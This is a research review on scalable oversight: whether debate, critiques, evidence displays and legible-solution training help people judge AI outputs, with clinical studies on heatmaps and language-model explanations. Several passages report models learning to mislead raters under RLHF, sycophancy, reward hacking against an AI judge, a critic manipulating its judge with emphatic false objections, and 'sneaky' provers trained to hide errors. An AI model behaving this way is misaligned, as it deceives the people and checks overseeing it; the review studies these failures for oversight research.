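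In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a language model for as long as they liked. Half first read two arguments by a language model, one for each answer. This format resembles "double consultancy" in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where two advisers make separate cases without responding to each other.

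People who read both arguments ended up answering 73 percent of questions correctly, compared with 69 percent for the others. Accuracy did not improve significantly more with the arguments than without them, and neither group beat the model's 75 percent. But when the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss when it was right. Although they had not planned this analysis, the result suggests that opposing arguments can reduce overreliance even when people know the AI's preferred answer.

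In the second study, 106 freelancers judged 48 answers by GPT-4 over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's reasoning with each answer and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time, and those without it 74 percent. Ten other people who did the research without any AI also averaged 73 percent.

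Doing research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Offering some of them a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who confirmed any one of GPT-4's claims may have taken that as support for its conclusion. The list was also weak, since experts thought only about 40 percent of its suggestions would help a non-expert.

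These results are compatible with the successful debates, because the baseline in Recchia and colleagues' studies was harder to beat. A judge who always agrees with a randomly assigned consultant scores 50 percent, so almost any useful information will improve on that. A person who always agreed with the AI in Recchia and colleagues' studies would have scored 75 percent. Assistance could improve on that only by helping people recognise the quarter of cases in which they should disagree, after they had learned that disagreeing was usually a mistake.

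### Evidence without a recommendation

If knowing the AI's answer biases people, a developer could leave the answer out. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes this and calls it evaluative AI. Miller compares two friends with good judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you the right decision and defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest.

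Miller thinks most AI that gives explanations resembles Bluster, because it offers a recommendation and reasons to accept it. A doctor who suspects a different disease gets little help in testing her own idea. Research on experts suggests that they use intuition to narrow the options and then look for evidence on each one, and Miller wants tools to support that process. He intends evaluative AI for fairly infrequent decisions with substantial consequences, where the person has time to explore, so it would not suit an emergency doctor with two minutes to read a scan. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working example that shows evidence for and against several skin cancer diagnoses.

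The first test was favourable. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked people to judge from six features whether a house had a low, medium or high price. The AI scored each feature by its weight of evidence:

Weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of it if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose that 60 percent of high-priced houses and 20 percent of the others have air conditioning. The ratio of these percentages is 3. Its logarithm, the weight, is positive, so air conditioning counts as evidence for a high price. A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts against the hypothesis. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this same ratio.

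One group saw the AI's prediction with the evidence for and against it. Another saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden, and a third saw the evidence on all three price ranges with no prediction. The third group made the most accurate judgments. Compared with people who saw the prediction, they relied less on the AI when it was wrong but were slightly more likely to go against it when it was right.

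People who saw evidence on every price range may have done better because they had more information, rather than because the prediction was hidden. They could also work out the prediction by comparing the total weights for the three ranges. Le and colleagues had made the ranges equally common in their data, so the range with the highest total weight was, in effect, the AI's prediction.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit in a test with more comparison groups. He had 375 people in Germany estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, based on 20 characteristics such as age, education and health. He measured their error with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better. Someone who always said 50 percent would score 0.25, and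 the AI scored 0.178.

| What participants saw | Participants | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| The AI's estimate | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| The AI's estimate and the evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The setup closest to Miller's proposal let people request evidence. That group had the worst average accuracy, but the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154). People who had evidence took longer than those who saw only the AI's estimate, with no measurable benefit.

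Kornowicz concludes that people used the evidence only superficially. Of the 91 participants who could request it, 57 opened the evidence on both sides for all four people. But they usually opened both sides within a few seconds of each other, which does not suggest that they were testing an idea of their own. They also seem to have thought less about the case. When asked how they had decided, 92 percent of participants without AI mentioned at least one of the person's characteristics, compared with 55 percent of those who could request evidence.

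The experiment was an imperfect test of Miller's idea. There were only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and participants had no range of hypotheses to explore. The evidence also consisted of SHAP scores, which do not show whether the AI's estimate is right. Unaided people were also nearly as accurate as the AI, so even good evidence could not have helped them much.

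### What the judge must still know

A judge who sees arguments for both sides needs some way to find out who is right when the advisers disagree about a fact. For the stories, she could use the marked quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different plot, and a judge who had not read the story could not tell.

In the debate about supersonic flights, the AI arguing for the true answer said that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied that a government cannot ban something that does not exist. A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle the matter at once, but one who has not must guess between two confident statements. The debate mainly showed the judge where to use the decisive knowledge, rather than giving it to her.

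The judge also has to recognise which points matter. A two-sided explanation that only lists mistakes somebody might have made, as in Palod and colleagues' example, gives her no reason to doubt this answer. A true objection can also be irrelevant. In an example from Le and colleagues, dense hair in a skin image counts heavily towards a diagnosis. A clinician would know to ignore the hair, but a patient might not.

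This is hardest when the facts on both sides are true, as the loan applicant's missed payments and long-held job may be. To decide, the loan officer has to know how much each fact changes the risk of default, and the arguments may not include that. Giving both sides equal space can even mislead her, because it may make a weak case for approval look as strong as a strong case for refusal.

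## Training models on the judgments of people who cannot fully check them

A loan officer who misjudges an explanation makes one bad decision, but if she is rating outputs to train a language model, the same mistake can affect every answer the model gives afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a language model into a useful assistant, people rate the model's outputs or choose the better of two. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings.

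Raters often have only a few minutes for each output and know less about the subject than the task requires. Developers may therefore show them an explanation or a critique to try to make their ratings more accurate.

### How approval can reward a wrong answer

Suppose a model can give either a plain, correct answer to a hard question or a wrong one with a fluent argument. The approval rates below are invented.

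| What raters see | Approve the plain right answer | Approve the convincing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60% | 70% |
| The answer and a general warning about errors | 45% | 55% |
| The answer and a critique that locates the error | 55% | 30% |

Training favours whichever answer earns more approval, so raters who see only the answers would teach the model to give the wrong one. The general warning makes them stricter, but the wrong answer stays 10 points ahead, so training still favours it. The critique changes what the model learns because it lowers approval of the wrong answer far more than approval of the right one. A user can sometimes benefit from accepting all answers more readily, if the AI is usually right. In training, however, a shift that affects all answers equally doesn't change which one is favoured, so an aid helps only if it makes raters better at telling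 right answers from wrong ones.

A related problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users uncritically. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which people's recorded preferences bias the reward toward agreement, and that bias makes the model more sycophantic.

### The 2024 experiment on misled raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with human raters. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer and the argument for it, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Raters judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

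For the questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' replies. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
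|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely did. In the first case, raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss. Raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training, so they were not putting in less effort.

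After training, the models' wrong answers were harder to spot. An untrained model might start an argument by defending one option and end by defending the other. Trained models argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for answers that were actually correct, its wrong answers misled raters far less often.

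Flaws in the experiment make it a poor guide to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task were never given the passage the questions were about. The language model was given so little of it that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could score only how plausible an argument sounded.

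Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on general preferences with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. They accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

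The original experiment still illustrates an extreme case, in which whoever sets the reward cannot check the answer. The rerun suggests that when both the model and the reward model have access to the evidence, correct answers can earn more reward than answers that only sound correct.

### Critiques for raters

One remedy is to train a model to point out flaws for the rater. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues did this for summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game. A rater could confirm this from the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

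Raters who saw up to eight critiques from the model found about 50 percent more flaws. To check whether raters were just accepting false objections, the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Raters found the hidden flaw 45 percent of the time with the model's critiques and 27 percent without them. The writers of those summaries judged 71 percent of assisted raters' objections valid, about the same as the 73 percent for unassisted raters.

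However, the model could not explain every flaw it could detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models recognised a bad answer with how well they described what was wrong with it, and found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and then rated critiques of it, and OpenAI trained a critic, CriticGPT, on their ratings. The critic caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, even though they typically spent around 50 minutes on each program.

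The critic also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques were more likely to include real bugs, but also false ones. Contractors who edited the critic's list caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24 percent of cases. Second raters who saw no critique rated "flawless" answers that badly only 6 percent of the time. Part of this difference arises because the raters with critiques saw only answers that the critic had flagged. A convincing false critique would also have lowered a rating, so the 24 percent may include some good answers.

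McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the improved ratings writes better code. They assumed it would, and acknowledged that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own, which training would amplify.

In a 2025 study, Recchia and colleagues gave some freelancers a list of points to look up when judging GPT-4's answers. These freelancers did no better than those without the list.

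### Debate as a source of reward labels

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on a weaker AI judge instead of human raters. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed, and the weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. For comparison, the judge also made decisions after hearing only from the solver. Neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an assigned answer, so this comparison is fairer than the one in the debate experiments, where consultants often had to argue for a wrong answer.

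The score, macro-F1, averages the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of cases it decided correctly.

| Solver and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
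| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, but remained significant. Where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before, which is the kind of change needed for training.

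Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Because there were only five pairings and the two conditions failed together, the experiment cannot show how much each condition matters. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers add mathematics problems and report that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability.

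Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94 to 99 percent of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings, so a developer could save money by asking for only one critique. The researchers measured only the accuracy of the labels and did not train a model on them.

### Training for solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first showed why this might be necessary. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

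The proposed remedy is a game with repeated rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns rewards for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. A new verifier learns from a mixture that includes these solutions, and the next round begins.

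The verifier became harder to fool, and contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training used the small verifier instead of human ratings. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and correct much more often, though still less often than those of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest that developers might reduce it by letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to rewrite the solution for a reader.

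The game worked when the verifier had used a thousandth of the larger model's computing power in its initial training, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two models were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow. The sneaky solutions also became harder for contractors to judge over the rounds, although the researchers warn that this part of the human study had design flaws. A developer who used the method would also end up with a model that is good at hiding mistakes.

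The game requires problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the larger model. It therefore can't be applied directly to tasks where nobody knows which answer is right.

### Debate training and reward hacking

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model without using known answers to set the rewards. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge replaces the human raters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title, explain that an AI agent's work on one task can run to millions of tokens (pieces of text), too much for people to rate quickly. People would instead write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

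Reward hacking occurs when a model earns higher rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. To measure it, the researchers used competition mathematics problems whose answers they knew but kept out of the debate training. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

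When the judge saw only the solution, the model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, even as its reward kept rising. In debate training, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level for many more training steps. Training on the known answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the solution-only peak and that result.

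A gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. Without known answers, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. An even weaker judge led to faster reward hacking, but letting the solver reply to the critic offset this.

The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that it pointed out specific mistakes but also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions had a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". In early runs with no limit on the length of its arguments, the critic won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they may also cut out objections that take longer to explain.

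Other attempts have had mixed results. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first evidence that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. They suspect the task was too easy for the model at the start, leaving it little to learn about real criticism. They also cite a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues in which adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through self-play added little. The research note *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* raises the concern that on hard-to-verify questions, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate.

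### Parts that remain matters of judgment

Debate and similar methods are supposed to break a hard question into parts that a person can check. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that some of those parts will still require judgment when AI systems research whether future AI systems are safe. Such research might include an experiment on a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. A person can check whether the experiment ran correctly, but someone must still judge how far its results apply to a different, more capable model, and experts may disagree.

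A loan officer who divides a decision into parts must likewise still weigh missed payments against a long-held job, but her bank can at least check how earlier loans turned out. With a new and more capable AI system, the outcome that would show whether people had weighed the evidence correctly might be the disaster that the research was supposed to prevent.

Dividing a task into parts may still help. Bowkis and colleagues accept that it is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often this is true. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could turn a vague judgment into smaller claims that a judge can assess, but their experiments used only tasks with known answers. The experiments on debate training and checkable solutions did too. Researchers need known answers to measure whether a method works, so there is little evidence about the tasks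 where these methods are most needed.

Combining the parts is also hard. Suppose ten studies all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten are wrong whenever one shared assumption is false, and only then, the chance is 20 percent. A reviewer could check each study carefully without noticing the shared assumption. AIs doing research may share more assumptions than human researchers do, because copies of one model have the same training.

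Training on reviewers' approval makes these errors harder to find, because the mistakes that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Bowkis and colleagues therefore propose testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can judge easily but other people cannot. Comparing non-experts' judgments with the experts' would show whether a method helps non-experts judge correctly, but the test would leave out questions on which experts are unreliable.

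## Evidence from clinical decisions

Clinicians have much of the expertise that volunteers in online experiments lack, so they should be among the people best able to use an AI's explanations. They also make the kind of high-stakes decisions that the sixth premise concerns. Most of the evidence about them comes from vignettes, which are descriptions of patients, often with scans or test results, that clinicians judge without treating anyone. With vignettes, researchers can deliberately give clinicians wrong advice and measure the effect, which would be unsafe with real patients.

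### Heatmaps from a biased model

In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in the medical journal JAMA on whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. They had each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray.

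Participants judged two cases without AI and six with an AI model's rating of each diagnosis. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six. In the other three, the researchers used models they had trained to be biased, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw heatmaps of the X-ray.

| AI model | Clinicians' accuracy without heatmaps | Clinicians' accuracy with heatmaps |
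|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Sound | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The harm from the biased models was almost four times as large as the benefit from the sound one. Heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the 11.3-point loss, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a 7.2-point recovery would leave more than a third of the loss. Heatmaps may have slightly increased the benefit of the sound model, but the confidence intervals for the gains with and without them overlap widely.

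The heatmaps seem to have made little difference. If they had made clinicians more willing to accept whatever the model predicted, accuracy with the biased models should have fallen further.

According to The Hospitalist, the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians shown the biased models' predictions more often diagnosed conditions that patients did not have. A clinician who makes this error could give antibiotics to a patient with heart failure.

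On these figures, the AI would raise clinicians' overall accuracy only if it were sound in more than about 67 percent of cases with heatmaps, or about 80 percent without them. The difference between these thresholds is as uncertain as the effect of the heatmaps.

### What clinicians would have needed to know

Some of the heatmaps did show the fault. In patients over 80, they highlighted areas of low bone density, which is irrelevant to pneumonia. To suspect from this that the model overestimated the chance of pneumonia in old people, a clinician had to know that a heatmap marks what influenced the model, not where the disease is. She also had to notice that the marked area was bone, remember that thin bones are a sign of age, and realise that the model might be using them to estimate the patient's age.

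The medical steps in this chain are easy for a hospital doctor, but the step about the model is not. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7 percent of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. The participants had the intuitions about disease that Chen and colleagues' theory requires, but many had no intuitions about how a model goes wrong.

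Knowing about bias might still not have been enough, because a heatmap shows which area of an image influenced the model but not which feature in that area did. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this the interpretability gap. Suppose an AI diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left part of a mole. If a dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, she will assume that the AI used it. But the same area might also contain a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark that the AI has learned to associate with melanoma. Chest X-rays present a similar problem because ribs overlie the lungs, so a highlighted rib can look like highlighted lung.

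Bias is also a pattern across many patients. A model that predicts pneumonia in an 82-year-old may well be right, and her case alone can't show that it would predict pneumonia in almost everyone her age. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* therefore recommends looking for systematic bias by combining explanations of the whole model with measures of fairness across groups. It also suggests comparing the model's correct and incorrect predictions. A developer or hospital can do this with hundreds of records, but a clinician can't do it from one patient. A plain warning that the model overestimates the likelihood of pneumonia in people over 80 would probably have helped the clinician more than the heatmap, but someone would have had to discover the bias first.

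### Neurosurgeons and brain tumours

Jabbour and colleagues used deliberately biased models, so clinicians might do better with a good model that makes ordinary mistakes. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, tested this with 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of whom were residents. Each classified the tumours in up to 25 brain scans as either glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans.

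The doctors answered three times for every scan, first on their own, then after seeing the AI's prediction, and finally after seeing a heatmap. The researchers had chosen the heatmap method from 16 candidates because it reflected the model's decision process most accurately. Average accuracy rose from 82.5 percent without help to 87.7 percent with the prediction and 88.5 percent with the heatmap. The second increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

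Jin and colleagues also report how many decisions fell into each combination of right and wrong, so readers can see how the heatmap affected reliance.

| Doctor's answer | Agreed with the AI when it was right (670 decisions) | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's prediction | 86.0% | 43.8% |
| After the prediction | 91.3% | 52.8% |
| After the heatmap | 91.9% | 51.7% |

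Seeing the AI's prediction made doctors agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong. When they then saw the heatmap, their agreement rose for right predictions and fell for wrong ones. This is the direction the fifth premise requires, but each change was about one point or less. Doctors changed only 13 of 759 answers after seeing the heatmap, nine correctly and four incorrectly.

One reason may be that each doctor had already committed to an answer twice by the time the heatmap appeared. A heatmap shown together with the prediction might have had more influence. Jin and colleagues put more weight on the content of the heatmaps, which gave no reasons and described no clinical features, and so did not help doctors recognise a wrong prediction. Doctors also rated how well the highlighted areas matched their own judgment, on a scale from 0 to 10. The heatmap for one wrong prediction scored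 4.13 and the heatmap for one right prediction scored 3.13, so a doctor who trusted plausible heatmaps would have trusted the wrong prediction more than the right one.

Before showing each heatmap, the researchers also asked the doctors whether they wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30 percent of the scans. They were more likely to want it when the AI disagreed with them. Focusing on disagreements is a sensible way to save effort, but it misses cases where the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. That had happened in 39 of the 89 decisions where the AI was wrong, and doctors corrected only three of these shared mistakes after seeing the heatmap.

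### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Unlike a heatmap, a language model can give reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result from a clinical experiment of this kind in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. The cases came from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but the radiologists wrote their own diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

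The researchers randomly assigned radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification, or a step-by-step explanation leading to a single diagnosis. The ranges in the table cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
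|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 (not significant) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 (p = 0.001) | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists given step-by-step explanations also did 7.2 points better than those given only the diagnosis (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2 points, p = 0.040). This comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. The difference was no longer significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.081) when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as the radiologists' experience and computer skills.

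The formats also differed in accuracy. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step increased the number of patients it was right about from 15 to 16 out of 20. One more right answer in 20 could raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows it by up to five percentage points, so this could account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations still had about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with those who saw only GPT-4's diagnosis. Second, they looked only at the patients for whom GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. For these patients, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage. Radiologists scored 94.0 percent with step-by-step explanations,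 95.8 percent with the list, 89.6 percent with the diagnosis alone and 77.6 percent without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues point out that the second analysis excludes the patients for whom the format made the most difference. But the format made that difference partly by changing GPT-4's answer. If the benefit comes from a better answer, a developer can have the model reason step by step and show the doctor only the diagnosis.

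The paper concludes that explaining the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors". The figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. They followed right diagnoses somewhat more often, which would mean they were better at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones if the difference is real. However, almost all of this increase came from cases where GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its explanation was wrong. Radiologists accepted 94.0 percent of these diagnoses with the step-by-step explanation and 81.2 percent with the diagnosis alone. If they had been checking the reasoning, the faulty explanations should have made them less willing to accept the diagnoses. They may instead have compared the diagnoses with their own readings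 of the scans.

Showing several options can make doctors more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. They accepted a wrong first suggestion more than twice as often with the list of five as with the bare diagnosis, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking about what it leaves out. The list also gave reasons for each option but none against.

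GPT-4 alone outscored every group of radiologists, including those given step-by-step explanations, so none of the formats produced complementary performance. A radiologist who copied the model's answers would have done better on this quiz. GPT-4 is well behind today's models. A more accurate model would leave radiologists fewer errors to catch, and those errors might be harder to spot.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

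Chanda and colleagues designed their AI system to make its diagnoses easier to interpret. It names the visual characteristics that dermatologists use to tell melanoma from a harmless mole and marks where each one appears. In the 2024 study, dermatologists were more confident in their own diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave these explanations than when it gave only a diagnosis, but they were not significantly more accurate.

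A second experiment did find a gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas caught and the share of moles recognised as harmless, was 79.9 percent when the dermatologists saw only the AI's diagnosis and 82.7 percent when they also saw its explanation (p = 0.013). That is fewer than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four did better with the explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

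Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why the later study succeeded. The earlier system displayed every explanation it generated, including low-confidence ones, while the later system displayed only its highest-confidence explanation. The later system was also more accurate (86.5 percent, compared with 81 percent), and its users did not have to rate their confidence and trust after each image. If the first reason is right, a shorter explanation was more useful than a complete one, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell.

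Some of the gain may also come from seeing the images twice, because every dermatologist saw them first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then again with explanations. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but people can get better at a task without remembering particular images. Having half the dermatologists start with the explanations would have settled this. Among the 25 dermatologists whose eye movements the researchers recorded with a dedicated device instead of a webcam, the gain was 2.3 points and not significant (p = 0.31), though a real effect could easily go undetected in a group this small.

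Dermatologists looked at more points on the screen when explanations were present, and in both phases they looked at more points when they disagreed with the AI. These eye-tracking data suggest that they did not simply glance at the explanation and accept it. They agreed with the AI slightly more often when it gave explanations, in 658 of 753 recorded decisions, compared with 644 without. Since the AI was usually right, agreeing more often would raise accuracy even if dermatologists had not become better at spotting its mistakes.

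### What other imaging studies found

The neurosurgeons and dermatologists appear to be fairly typical. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias.

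Explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that measured either. Ud Din and colleagues also count 23 of 34 studies as showing a positive effect on diagnostic decisions, but this figure overstates what explanations contributed. It includes the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent, nearly all of which came from the AI's prediction, before they had seen a heatmap.

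Only six studies directly tested whether explanations made clinicians safer, for instance by including wrong predictions on purpose. Two found that they did, two found that they made clinicians less safe, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the unfavourable studies, 28 clinicians became less accurate at diagnosing breast cancer as the AI's explanations became more detailed. Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment, in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their overreliance on wrong suggestions. The reviewers did not count this experiment among the 51 because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand.

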